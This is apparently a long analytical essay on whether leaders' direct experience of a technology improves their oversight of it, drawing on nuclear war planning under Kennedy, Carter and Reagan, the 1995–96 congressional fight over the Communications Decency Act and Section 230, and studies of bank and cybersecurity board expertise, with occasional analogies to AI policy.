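SIOP-63, a version of the US nuclear war plan, took effect in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. It had five main attack options, two of which were meant to avoid cities. But the guidance still required a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had pushed for the new options, but he did not then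 restructure the plan, and Burr concludes that the massive overkill remained.

Some of the resistance was technical, because choosing targets during a war requires working communications, which the planners expected a Soviet attack to destroy. But the planners also doubted that the Soviets would spare American cities in return, so they had little enthusiasm for the options Kennedy wanted, and they controlled how his wishes became flight times and aiming points. They spent eight months working full-time on SIOP-63, while Kennedy had a briefing and a few meetings. Richard Nixon, who had his own briefing a week after taking office in 1969, found the attack options horrifying and asked for smaller ones, which took more than a decade to arrive.

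### Carter's training and his directive

Carter knew more about nuclear technology than any other president. In 1952, as a young naval officer, he joined Admiral Hyman Rickover's programme to build nuclear submarines and studied reactor physics. He led a team that helped dismantle a damaged reactor at Chalk River in Canada, where radiation limited each man's turn inside to about 90 seconds. He left the navy in 1953, after his father died, before he could serve on a nuclear submarine.

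As president, Carter took an unusually close interest in how he would command a nuclear war. He flew in the airborne command post within weeks of taking office and took part in drills for a missile attack. Such drills can expose a slow procedure or a confusing message, and they give participants a vivid sense of how little time there is. An attack by land-based Soviet missiles would have come with about 25 minutes' warning.

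On 25 July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which the National Security Archive (2012) describes as an attempt to give presidents more flexibility in planning and fighting a nuclear war. The directive required American forces to be able to pursue "specific policy objectives" chosen during the conflict (Carter, 1980). The White House had kept the State Department out of the work on the directive, so fewer people were in a position to object.

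Much of this flexibility did not exist. According to Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official cited in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, the planners in Omaha had defined a city in such a way that an attack ordered to spare cities would still have obliterated every one of them. The smaller attacks were so large that Soviet leaders could not have told them from a full one. PD-59 also allowed the president to launch missiles while a Soviet attack was still in flight, but the planners regarded that as a military matter and did not offer it to him as a real choice.

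Carter's knowledge of reactor physics did not help here, because the fault lay in a definition. He might have found it by naming a Soviet city, asking the planners in Omaha to exempt it, and asking how many of its people would survive. Nobody seems to have asked them that on his behalf. But he left office six months after signing the directive, so he had little time to check whether the planners had followed it.

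### Reagan's exercise and briefings

Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years, but his aides thought he knew too little about how he would use them. In November 1981 he took part in a simulated missile-attack conference at the Pentagon. On 26 February 1982 he received his first full SIOP briefing, shortly before a large command exercise called Ivy League. According to the briefing outline, a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if they had no civil defence. The outline also listed the options for sparing cities and for launching under attack, so Reagan probably heard about choices that were not available to him.

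In the exercise, William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, played the president. On the fourth day, a simulated 5,000-megaton Soviet attack killed his character in the White House, and Richard Helms, a former CIA director playing the vice president, ordered the retaliation. Reagan had visited the players on the first day and seen a preview of the attack, in which much of the map of the United States turned red. Thomas Reed, the aide who had arranged the briefings, thought Reagan's questions showed him "working to understand the incredible consequences". But Reagan's diary for that day mentions only some speeches, and the National Security Archive says his reaction remains unknown.

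Richard Schweiker, the health secretary, was among the officials who practised taking over if the president died. He had difficulty understanding the briefing on the SIOP, the nuclear war plan, even though he had served on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress. A CIA official who observed him concluded that most successors would need to be taught a great deal in a very short time.

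That September Reagan signed a directive on hiding and dispersing presidential successors, which was a practical result on a problem the exercises had rehearsed. But neither the briefing nor the exercise is known to have changed the target list.

In October 1983, Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, a few weeks before it aired. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and that the country had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. On 18 November, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, briefed him again on the war plan. He called it "a most sobering experience". The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* says he learned that a "winnable" war would kill at least 60 million people. It also calls this his first briefing on the plan,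 but his first was 21 months earlier.

In January 1984 Reagan gave a noticeably warmer speech about the Soviet Union. The film may have influenced him, but he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before he saw it, and he drew a conclusion from it that he already held. Other events may also have influenced him or his advisers. His government was starting to learn that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, had frightened Soviet leaders. Earlier that year, Weinberger and Vessey had played in a war game, Proud Prophet, in which following standard policy killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. Truly limited options reached the SIOP only in the late 1980s, after Weinberger had insisted on them.

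### WarGames and computer security

Another film, *WarGames* (1983), had a clearer effect. In it, a teenager uses his home computer to dial into a military one and nearly starts a nuclear war, thinking it is a game. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. A few days later, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, he described the plot and asked Vessey whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

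Fifteen months after the question, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on the security of the government's computers and telecommunications. It gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Members of Congress objected to giving an intelligence agency so much authority over civilian computers, and a 1987 law made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for standards on unclassified systems.

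Reagan knew little about computers, and the film's plot was far-fetched in places, but its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had warned in 1967 that computers with remote users would be hard to secure. Ware's warning reached the president through the film, after more conventional routes had achieved much less in sixteen years. Other officials were already working on the problem, and a directive might have come eventually without the film. Even so, Kaplan traces a specific policy back to a specific question, and no one can do the same for *The Day After*.

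Reagan already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and *The Day After* made him feel it more strongly. *WarGames* alerted him to a possible weakness, which he could ask Vessey to check. Vessey also had less to lose from a frank answer than Power had in 1961, when Power was questioned about his own plan. A film about AI worried Joe Biden in 2023, but a president's reaction to a film is most useful when somebody then checks whether the events in it could happen.

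### Military service, combat and experience in office

Four presidents are too few to show whether experience generally improves such decisions. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) compares the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004 with how often they started military disputes and wars. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start them, along with former rebels. Horowitz and Stam argue that military service makes people more comfortable with using force, while combat also teaches them how much harm it does.

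Soldiers may differ from civilians in ways that led them to enlist. Comparing soldiers who fought with soldiers who did not somewhat reduces this selection effect, because whether a recruit sees combat depends partly on whether a war breaks out, though it also depends on rank, posting and willingness to volunteer. The pattern is also a poor guide to individuals. Carter and Reagan had both served without seeing combat, and Carter was not eager for war.

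The finding offers only loose support, by analogy, for the worry that daily use makes an AI system feel safer than it is. Starting a war is a different decision from regulating a product, and people who use a chatbot daily do see its small failures. Nobody has shown that ministers become more careful after living through an AI accident or reckless from using AI alone.

In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), Elizabeth Saunders asked whether a president who knows little about foreign policy can make up for it by appointing advisers who know a lot. She compared the American decisions to fight Iraq in 1991, under George H. W. Bush, and in 2003, under his son George W. Bush. Several of the same people advised both presidents, including Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Paul Wolfowitz. The father had been CIA director, envoy to China and vice president, while the son had been governor of Texas.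 Saunders argues that the father could monitor his advisers better, and that they prepared more carefully because they knew he would notice gaps. In her account, the son's experienced advisers had more freedom to pursue their own plans, and their experience did not make up for his inexperience.

This comparison is better than most in the history of war because many of the advisers were the same, but it covers only two decisions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them, the second war had a much more ambitious aim, and the advisers had moved to different jobs.

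Her argument applies to technology better than Horowitz and Stam's, because any leader who depends on experts has to notice when they have skipped something. But the experience she studied was years of making foreign policy and dealing with others who make it. The closest equivalent for AI would be running a regulator or a large computing project, which is very different from using a chatbot. Even that experience may not be enough. Eisenhower had more military experience than any other president of the period, and he monitored his planners well enough to suspect them and send a scientist to inspect their work. The scientist confirmed his suspicions, but the plan still went into effect the following April.

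## The US Congress and the internet, 1995 to 2021

Presidents depended on briefers to learn about secret nuclear war plans, but members of Congress could try the internet themselves with a computer, a modem and a telephone line. In 1995 only a few of them used it regularly. That year, members wrote two opposing proposals for regulating it. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted to make it a crime to expose children to indecent material online. Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted to protect online companies that tried to moderate what their users posted. Congress passed both proposals in the same Act. The Supreme Court struck down the main provisions of Exon's proposal in 1997, but Cox and Wyden's survived and is now known as Section 230.

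### The blue binder

About seven million Americans used dial-up internet services at the start of 1995, according to CAFE's *The Pollution of Computer Communications*. Exon introduced his Communications Decency Act that February, but his most effective evidence came later, from campaigners. Donna Rice Hughes, of the anti-pornography group Enough Is Enough, believed senators were picturing the sort of nudity found in *Playboy*. Kara Swisher's *aol.com* (1998), a book on America Online (AOL), describes how Hughes gave lunch guests on Capitol Hill envelopes containing the titles of pornographic photographs. Afterwards a fellow campaigner showed Exon's staff the pictures themselves at his office, and the staff printed some and put them in a blue binder.

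On 9 June Exon told the Senate about this "remarkable demonstration". He offered the binder to any colleague who wanted "a firsthand look" and warned that a child could reach the same material in a few clicks (Congressional Record, 1995). Five days later, shortly before the vote, he invited senators to see it at his desk.

The pictures were real and free to anyone who looked for them, but they had little bearing on the disputed part of the bill, which concerned "indecent" material. Obscene material has no constitutional protection, and federal law already banned sending it, or child pornography, by computer, so the binder's worst pages mainly supported a ban that already existed. "Indecent" is a much wider term, which can cover swear words and frank discussion of sex that adults have a right to read. Bill Burrington, AOL's lobbyist, thought senators would have learned more from a second binder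 of pages on safe sex and breast cancer, which a prosecutor might also call indecent.

### How much the bill's supporters had used the internet

Exon's own use of the internet is hard to establish. CAFE says he openly admitted he had never used it, but cites no source for this and gets both his age and the Senate vote wrong. According to Swisher, he was proud of having been around when the government used the network for military information, and said he "knew all about the information superhighway". In the Senate, however, he did not claim to be an expert, and said the demonstration had covered details he had not fully known. He probably knew the internet from briefings, news reports and that demonstration, and had used it little or not at all.

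Sources conflict on how many of Exon's colleagues used the internet. Cox (2022), in *Section 230*, draws on a legislative history by the lawyer Robert Cannon, *The Legislative History of Senator Exon's Communications Decency Act* (1996). Cox reports that 52 percent of the senators who voted for the bill had no internet connection, and that more than half of all senators, including Exon, had no email address. Thaler (1995), in *From the Senate floor*, says that 74 of the 100 senators used the internet to inform their constituents. Since 84 senators voted for the bill, Cox's percentage implies that about 44 of them had no connection, so at most 56 senators were connected, fewer than Thaler's 74. Thaler's figure may include senators whose staff published documents through a shared system, which would not show whether the senators had seen the internet themselves.

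Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, who led the opposition, did use the internet. He held town meetings on it, wrote to people abroad and looked up maps. He told the Senate that he probably used it more than most people and had been unable to find some of the things in Exon's binder, though he did not doubt they were online. His experience shows how personal use can mislead, because his browsing reflected his own interests and was a poor guide to what a curious twelve-year-old would find.

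### Cox, Wyden and the Prodigy ruling

In May 1995 a New York judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that the online service Prodigy was responsible for an anonymous user's message accusing an investment bank of fraud. An earlier ruling had protected its rival CompuServe in a similar case, but the judge treated Prodigy differently because it had rules against insults and bad taste, while CompuServe let anything through. Under this ruling, a company that removed some bad messages became liable for the ones it missed, so its safest policy was to remove nothing.

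Cox built his own computers and had used both services. He liked Prodigy's light moderation and expected CompuServe's lack of it to become a bigger problem. He calls Wyden one of the "tech mavens" of the House but does not describe what Wyden did online. Cox was writing 27 years later about his own achievement, so his account needs some caution. A lawyer who had never been online could also have recognized the ruling's perverse incentive by reading it. But Cox knew what users would lose if Prodigy stopped moderating, which probably helped him see sooner that the ruling mattered.

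Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of something somebody else posted. A service may also remove, in good faith, material it considers objectionable without becoming liable for what it leaves up. The person who wrote an illegal post remains liable for it, and federal criminal law still applies to everyone.

Exon's text took nearly the opposite approach. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly made indecent material available to a person under 18, or knowingly let others use their equipment to do so. It exempted companies that only provided a connection, and people who took reasonable and effective steps to keep children out. Wagner (1995), in *The 'Exon Bill'*, pointed out that the text merely extended existing telephone rules. But unlike a telephone caller, who usually knows who has answered, someone posting to a public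 message board does not know who will read the post.

### The votes and the Supreme Court

The Senate adopted Exon's amendment by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June 1995, and the House adopted Cox and Wyden's by 420 to 4 on 4 August. The House was probably the less connected chamber, since only 26 percent of its members had an email address. But a few members who knew the subject, along with Speaker Newt Gingrich, who publicly attacked Exon's plan, seem to have persuaded a great many who did not. Cox and Wyden's amendment was also easy to vote for because it was titled the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act and nobody spoke against it.

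Negotiators from the two chambers then had to write a single bill. Senators who had voted against online pornography in June did not want to appear to change their minds, so the negotiators kept both texts. On 1 February 1996 the House passed the combined Telecommunications Act by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. Most representatives who had supported Cox and Wyden therefore voted for Exon's ban too. President Bill Clinton signed the Act a week later and predicted that the courts would reject its indecency provisions.

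In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's indecency provisions because they suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. One of its arguments depended on how chat rooms work. Anyone who disliked a discussion could announce that his 17-year-old child was reading it, and the adults would then have to stop or risk prosecution. Two justices would have kept the ban for messages that an adult knowingly sent only to minors. The justices could see the problem without being keen internet users because they relied on the trial judges' long findings on how the internet worked, written after the judges had watched it demonstrated in court.

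### Both groups against the four tests

Neither group asked many questions that could have changed its plans. Leahy had proposed that the Attorney General first study existing laws and filtering software, but the Senate replaced his text with Exon's after a debate limited to about two hours. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which opposed the bill, reported that the first hearing on the issue took place on 24 July, almost six weeks after that vote (CDT, 1995). Exon had at least consulted the Justice Department and the online services, and had revised his text several times. Cox and Wyden's bill went from introduction to a vote in five weeks. Nobody opposed it in the debate, so nobody pressed them on what should happen when a company knowingly leaves up illegal material that its users post.

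Exon's side was better at spotting false assurances from the industry, which told Congress that parents could rely on filtering software. Swisher writes that some filters set to block "sex" also blocked "Sussex" and "Essex". *Unsafe at Any [Modem] Speed* (Sekulow and Henderson, 1996), which defended the law, pointed out that filters went out of date whenever new sites appeared. Cox and Wyden hoped their bill would encourage better filters. But Exon's ally Charles Grassley told the Senate that 83.5 percent of the photographs on the internet were pornographic, citing a study from Carnegie Mellon University. Regular internet users had good reason to find the figure absurd, and critics soon showed that most of the study's material came from commercial adult bulletin boards, which were not part of the public internet.

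Exon was right that children could reach this material and that some adults used computers to approach children. He also told the Senate that he did not want to pass a law only to see it struck down, and that he was "very confident" his bill would survive in court, but he was wrong about the courts. Many of his supporters may not have shared his confidence. Several told Leahy that the courts could sort it out, and Leahy said some knew the bill was unconstitutional. Cybertelecom's *Sen. James Exon* (2012) says that most members had never been online and that none wanted to look soft on pornography. If so, a year's experience of the internet might have changed few votes.

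The Senate gained very little by not waiting for Leahy's study. The study would have been due 150 days after the Act became law, in early July 1996, and federal judges had already blocked the indecency provisions by then. Section 230 was better timed, because it reversed the Prodigy ruling before companies had built their businesses around that ruling. Acting early also had a drawback, because whole industries came to depend on Section 230's protection, and Congress made no major exception to it until 2018.

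### What the early users understood and what they missed

Members of Congress who used the internet arguably saw how it differed from older media. Cox notes that television had a few broadcasters and a passive audience, whereas online every user could be a broadcaster. No regulator could check that much material in advance, and much of it would come from abroad. Section 230 suits such a medium well. Shops that publish customers' reviews and sites that host home-repair videos would be much riskier to run if they could be sued over each post.

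At least one senator who used the internet and opposed Exon's bill seems to have exaggerated its reach. According to the Congressional Record, the senator warned in October 1995 that a botanist who clicked on an article about wild orchids, and found an obscene film of that name, could face prosecution. But Exon's June text was aimed at people who knowingly made or supplied such material.

The case against the users is that they generalised from a small and mostly civil internet. Some of what they missed was already happening. AOL learned from a television reporter in December 1991 that its members were exchanging images of child abuse. Swisher writes that its customer service staff had no record of any complaint. People traded the images by email and in unmonitored private chat rooms, where a satisfied customer would not have seen them. AOL left those rooms unmonitored to protect its members'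 privacy, and chat accounted for about a quarter of the hours it billed.

Police and victims saw more of the harm online. At the July 1995 hearing, Donelle Gruff, a young woman from Florida, testified that the operator of a bulletin board had asked her sexual questions, followed her to another board and then come to her house several times. According to the Congressional Record, Exon credited his law in 1996 with making companies more careful, citing Prodigy's quick response after a 10-year-old girl had a bad experience online, though one case is not enough to establish that the law was the reason.

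Other harms would have been much harder to predict. In 1995 people mostly chose what to read, and software that selects posts to hold each user's attention became common only later. Some courts have also applied Section 230 to sites that seemed complicit in crimes. Cox acknowledges this but says the text does not protect such sites. In 2018 Congress removed part of the protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking, and Wyden, by then in the Senate, was one of two senators who voted against the change.

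Exon also looks less naive about technology than he did in 1997. The Supreme Court doubted that most sites could check ages, but Exon had argued that the internet's design could change and that some sites already used credit cards or PINs. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to verify visitors' ages, though that law covers far less speech than Exon's did.

Politicians have since learned about the platforms by being the targets of posts and by having their own posts removed. Joe Biden called for the repeal of Section 230 during the 2020 campaign, citing Facebook's refusal to take down advertisements that made false claims about him. Senator Rand Paul, who had joined Wyden in opposing the 2018 change, said, according to a Fox News headline, that his experience with YouTube and Google had changed his mind about platforms' liability. Such experience is first-hand,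 but it comes from unusual users with a personal grievance.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had its own experts when it debated Exon's bill. In 1972 it had created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the effects of new technology, under a board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber. The office had about 140 permanent staff, cost roughly $20 million a year, and produced about 750 reports in all. The Congressional Record shows that on the day of the Exon vote, Senator Carol Moseley-Braun used the office's estimate that Education Department programmes had provided $208 million for school technology in 1988. But the new Republican majority was cutting Congress's own budget, and the office closed on 29 September 1995, before Congress had finished the telecommunications bill.

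Gingrich, the Speaker who opposed Exon's plan and had put congressional records online, supported the closure. He thought members could talk to scientists themselves. Some could, but a member who calls a scientist gets one person's opinion and may not know whom else to ask. The office's staff could spend a year or more comparing studies, and outside reviewers from opposing sides checked their drafts.

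Its 1983 review of research on polygraph tests found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Nobody could have learned this just from taking or watching a test, because it depended on error rates across many people. Congress banned most private employers from using the tests in 1988. A similar study in 1995 could have checked the 83.5 percent figure that Grassley cited, tested the filters and estimated how many websites could afford to verify ages.

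Critics complained that the office's reports often arrived after the debate was over. The Senate had refused to wait for Leahy's study, so it might not have waited for a report from the office either. A report also could not have made it politically safe to vote against the bill that the binder was used to promote. Congress has since rebuilt some of the lost capacity at the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, which set up a science and technology team in 2019.

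### Tubes, advertisements and a fictional teenager

Critics often cite three later episodes as proof that Congress does not understand the internet, and they now make a similar complaint about lawmakers who have never used AI. In June 2006 Ted Stevens, the 82-year-old chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke against a net neutrality rule that would have stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. He called the internet "a series of tubes" and blamed congestion for a message from his staff that had taken days to arrive.

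Stevens's metaphor was more accurate than its reputation suggests, since engineers call network connections pipes and these can fill up. His example was weaker, because an email delay of several days almost certainly came from a faulty mail server. The committee rejected the rule on an 11–11 tie, so Stevens's vote mattered, but all but one of the other Republicans voted the same way. The full Senate never voted on the wider bill.

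In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before 44 senators after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million of the site's users. Orrin Hatch, who was 84, asked how Facebook could sustain a business in which users did not pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. Hatch may well have known the answer, because he went on to say that free sites could make money in other ways if they were open about it. He had also sponsored a law on police access to data stored abroad, which Congress had passed the month before. Richard Durbin made a point about privacy with a better question that required no technical knowledge. He asked whether Zuckerberg would share the name of the hotel where he had spent the previous night, and Zuckerberg said no.

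Each senator had five minutes, too little time to pursue an evasive answer. Congress passed no general privacy law in the next three years, but its members mainly disagreed about whether one should override state laws and let individuals sue. People who understand Facebook's business well can be on either side of these political disputes.

In the third episode, at a hearing on 30 September 2021, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut asked Facebook's head of safety whether the company would "commit to ending finsta", as if finsta were one of its products. A finsta is a second Instagram account that a teenager keeps secret, often from parents. Blumenthal had explained the term correctly earlier in the hearing, but the clip that spread online left out his explanation.

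None of these embarrassing moments can be shown to have produced a bad law, and two produced no law at all. The Exon binder did far more damage because it was a skilful demonstration. Poor questions do harm in other ways, by using up scarce time and letting a witness leave without explaining much.

At the same hearing, Blumenthal described a more useful experiment by his staff, who had opened an Instagram account for a fictional 13-year-old girl and followed a few easily found accounts about extreme dieting and eating disorders. Within a day, he said, the app was recommending only accounts that promoted eating disorders and self-injury. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn had written to Facebook in August to ask about its research on teenagers, but the company's reply did not disclose its findings. The *Wall Street Journal* then published leaked internal research in which many teenage girls who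 already felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram made them feel worse.

The leaked surveys reported how girls felt. The test account added evidence of what the software did, how quickly it did it, and that it was still doing it, so the company could not answer by disputing the wording of a survey. The account was also a fairer test than Exon's binder, because the staff recorded what the app sent after a few initial choices rather than searching for the worst pictures they could find. It still could not show how often this happened to ordinary 13-year-olds, since the staff had started with accounts about extreme dieting. A second test account that started with football or music would have been an easy comparison.

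Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced a bill on children's online safety in February 2022. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Civil liberties groups objected that the bill's vague wording would make platforms remove lawful speech, which was also one of the main objections to Exon's bill.

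## Company directors overseeing bank risk and computer security

The Senate voted on Exon's amendment only once, so researchers can't test whether senators who had spent a year online would have voted differently. Company boards provide better statistical evidence because thousands of them do much the same job at the same time. Directors appoint the chief executive, approve major plans and are supposed to notice when managers take too much risk. Companies publish their directors' careers, so researchers can count how many directors have worked in finance or studied computing, and compare those counts with losses, share prices or reported data breaches.

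This is still not an experiment. Companies choose their directors, good candidates choose among companies, and researchers cannot tell from a list of past jobs what a director asked at a meeting. These problems matter a great deal in research on the 2007–2008 banking crisis, where two detailed studies of bank directors reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Bank boards in the 2008 crisis

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the 29 largest German banks, 13 of them mostly state-owned. In German companies, a separate supervisory board appoints and monitors the managers. Hau and Thum looked up the careers of 593 board members and gave each person one point for each of 14 criteria they met. Six criteria concerned financial experience, such as having worked in a bank or traded in American markets. The rest covered management experience and degrees in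 business or economics.

Politicians and officials held many of the board seats at state-owned banks. Among board members who represented the owners, 14 percent at state-owned banks had ever worked in a bank, compared with 37 percent at private ones. The shares with experience in American financial markets, where the crisis began, were 3 and 21 percent.

Hau and Thum could add up the losses of 25 of the banks from January 2007 to September 2008. State-owned banks lost, on average, three times as much as private ones relative to their size. Across all 25, banks whose boards had more financial experience lost less. An increase of one standard deviation in experience, roughly a typical difference between two banks, lowered the natural logarithm of losses relative to assets by 0.46. Hau and Thum call this a 46 percent reduction, but a fall of 0.46 in the logarithm is a reduction of about 37 percent,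 which is still large. Neither education nor management experience was clearly related to losses.

American banks showed a very different pattern. Minton, Taillard and Williamson studied them in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), whose final version appeared in a journal in 2014 as *Financial expertise of the board, risk taking, and performance*. Their sample had between 193 and 322 listed banks and similar institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. They looked only at independent directors, who do not work for the bank. They classed a director as a financial expert if he or she worked in finance, had a finance job in another kind of company, taught a related subject or invested professionally. Experts made up 22 percent of independent directors in 2003 and 27 percent in 2008.

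Shares in these institutions lost 40 percent on average in 2007 and 2008. Where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher, they lost about 5 percentage points more. In the larger half of the sample, a proportion 10 percentage points higher corresponded to a return nearly 5 points lower. The result for larger banks held when Minton and colleagues controlled for each bank's property lending and mortgage securities, but the result for the whole sample did not.

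The banks with more experts on their boards were already taking more risk before the crisis. Their share prices moved more from day to day, and the larger ones held less capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Across the whole sample, their shares had also done better in 2006.

### Why the two studies disagree

Shareholders can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else. For example, a bank might have $100 million of assets, funded by $95 million from depositors and $5 million from shareholders. If it makes a trade with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $15 million, it loses $2.5 million on average. The shareholders would keep any gain but can lose only their $5 million, so they make $2.5 million on average. If the trade fails, the depositors or the government that insures them lose the other $10 million. A director who knows nothing about finance might reject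 this trade out of caution, while one who understands finance might approve it on the shareholders' behalf.

In a summary of their work from 2011, Minton and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their results. Another is that experts let their banks take more risk because they were familiar with complex financial instruments. That would resemble the worry that using AI every day makes it feel safer than it is. Minton and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

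Different incentives could explain the two studies' conflicting results if American experts used their knowledge to pursue risk and German experts used it to limit risk. Hau and Thum expected politicians to prefer caution because a bank's employees are also voters, so the state-owned banks' losses seem more likely to reflect a failure to understand the risks than a deliberate gamble. But Germany's private banks had shareholders too, and their more experienced boards still lost less.

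This explanation also fits German cooperative banks poorly. Their owners are usually their customers, who each have one vote regardless of how much they have invested, so directors have less reason to take risks on behalf of large shareholders. Yet Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, found that among 200 regional cooperative banks, those with more financial expertise on the board took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

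State ownership, rather than the directors' knowledge, may explain much of the German result. The state-owned banks earned about €40,000 a year per employee before the crisis, compared with €200,000 at the private banks, and a bank with a weak business may buy risky securities to raise its income. Governments had also guaranteed the state-owned banks' new borrowing until 2005. To isolate the board's effect, Hau and Thum used only the differences in financial experience that they could predict from state ownership and the share of political appointees. A chief executive could not easily have influenced either factor, which helps rule out the possibility that reckless executives had picked ignorant directors.

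The method assumes that state ownership affected losses only through the board. Hau and Thum defend this assumption by reporting that the state-owned banks had borrowed less relative to their equity than the private ones, and paid their executives only about 10 percent less. Both are reasonable replies, but 25 banks are too few to separate the effect of a bank's directors from that of its owner.

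The studies also differed in whom they counted as knowledgeable. Only 12 percent of the American experts were commercial bankers, and about a third had finance jobs outside the financial industry, so the chief accountant of a supermarket chain would have qualified. Hau and Thum gave extra points for recent market experience and for having worked at the same bank. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, cite a study of 479 American banks in which financial experience gained inside the bank was associated with more capital and less bailout money, while the effect of outside experience was unclear.

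Hau and colleagues say that the vast majority of the studies they reviewed found a significant link between board competence and bank performance. But their table omits the two studies that linked expertise to greater risk, Minton's and Froneberg's. It also relies heavily on measures of profit, which can look excellent until a crisis.

Selection could explain part of the American result, since a bank that wants to take risks may recruit financial experts to help. Minton and colleagues found no evidence that powerful chief executives had chosen experts to approve their plans. But boards changed too little for them to compare the same bank before and after it hired an expert. They also accept that risk-seeking banks might have done even worse without one.

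Perhaps every board needs a minimum of financial knowledge, and further knowledge adds more confidence than caution. The German state-owned banks fit this idea, but the American evidence does not obviously support it, because Minton and colleagues got similar results when they compared boards that had at least one independent expert with boards that had none. The comparison is imperfect because American boards usually include the chief executive, so even boards without independent experts usually had a banker as a member.

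Since 2009, German law has required supervisory boards as a whole to have the necessary "knowledge, skills and experience". When Hau and colleagues scored the 17 surviving banks again for 2023, most had improved only slightly, and the regulator had rejected very few candidates. They also discuss Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that ran into a liquidity crisis in March 2023. Its directors had included the head of a drug company and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars whose exceptional knowledge was in technology rather than banking.

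### Independent risk managers

A board can also rely on employees whose job is to find risks, if they are strong enough to resist the managers who profit from taking them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies. According to the 2013 published version, banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was also followed by lower risk and higher profits.

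This evidence is stronger in one respect than the evidence on directors, because Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks. The result therefore cannot be explained just by some banks having always been cautious and always had good risk managers. However, a bank that became more cautious might have strengthened its risk management at the same time. They tried to allow for this too, but no statistical adjustment can fully rule it out.

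Appointing a chief risk officer does not seem to be enough to control a bank's risk. Minton and colleagues recorded whether each bank reported having a chief risk officer or a separate risk committee. Neither was clearly related to the volatility of the bank's shares, and banks with a risk officer had significantly better returns in the crisis in only two of six calculations. A director without a financial background can ask who sets the risk officer's pay, whether the officer can speak to the board without the chief executive present, and which proposals the officer has blocked in the past year. The answers would tell the director a lot about how independent the officer is, but somebody would still have to judge whether the blocked proposals were the dangerous ones.

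### Directors who oversee computer security

Few directors know much about computer security, so many boards oversee it without an expert. *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants. It concludes that oversight by directors without expertise is often mostly symbolic, even when they try hard and do the same things as expert directors. They receive the same reports and set aside time for questions, but they tend to ask "How are we doing?" or, after reading about an attack on another company, "Could that happen to us?"

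A security chief can easily give a reassuring answer to both. Some boards also depend on the same executive to teach them about security, choose the measures of success and explain how to oversee the programme. A former director of the Nasdaq stock exchange said that most boards can only "assess the credibility of the executives that are put in front of them". Kennedy depended in much the same way on the people who wrote the nuclear war plan.

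The directors without expertise generally thought their oversight was adequate. The experts disagreed, but expert directors and consultants have an interest in saying that boards need more experts. The security chiefs' testimony is more persuasive because they also widely regarded self-serving reports by security chiefs as a serious problem, which reflects badly on their own profession. The interviews explain well how oversight can fail without anyone being lazy or dishonest, but they do not show how often it fails or whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer attacks.

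In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies must tell investors, proposed that companies disclose whether any director had expertise in cybersecurity. Companies would not have had to appoint an expert, but those without one might have felt pressure to find one. The SEC dropped this requirement from its final rule in 2023 after objections from companies and others. It accepted that managers do most of the work of designing and running security, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee them without specialist knowledge, as they do in other technical fields.

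*Inexpert Supervision* challenges that reasoning, because the non-expert directors' confidence came from their general business experience. New York's financial regulator was stricter in 2023, requiring boards to have "sufficient understanding of cybersecurity-related matters to exercise oversight". The SEC's rule still requires companies to describe how their boards oversee security, but a description of meetings and reports would look much the same whether or not the directors understood them.

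### Why counting data breaches can mislead

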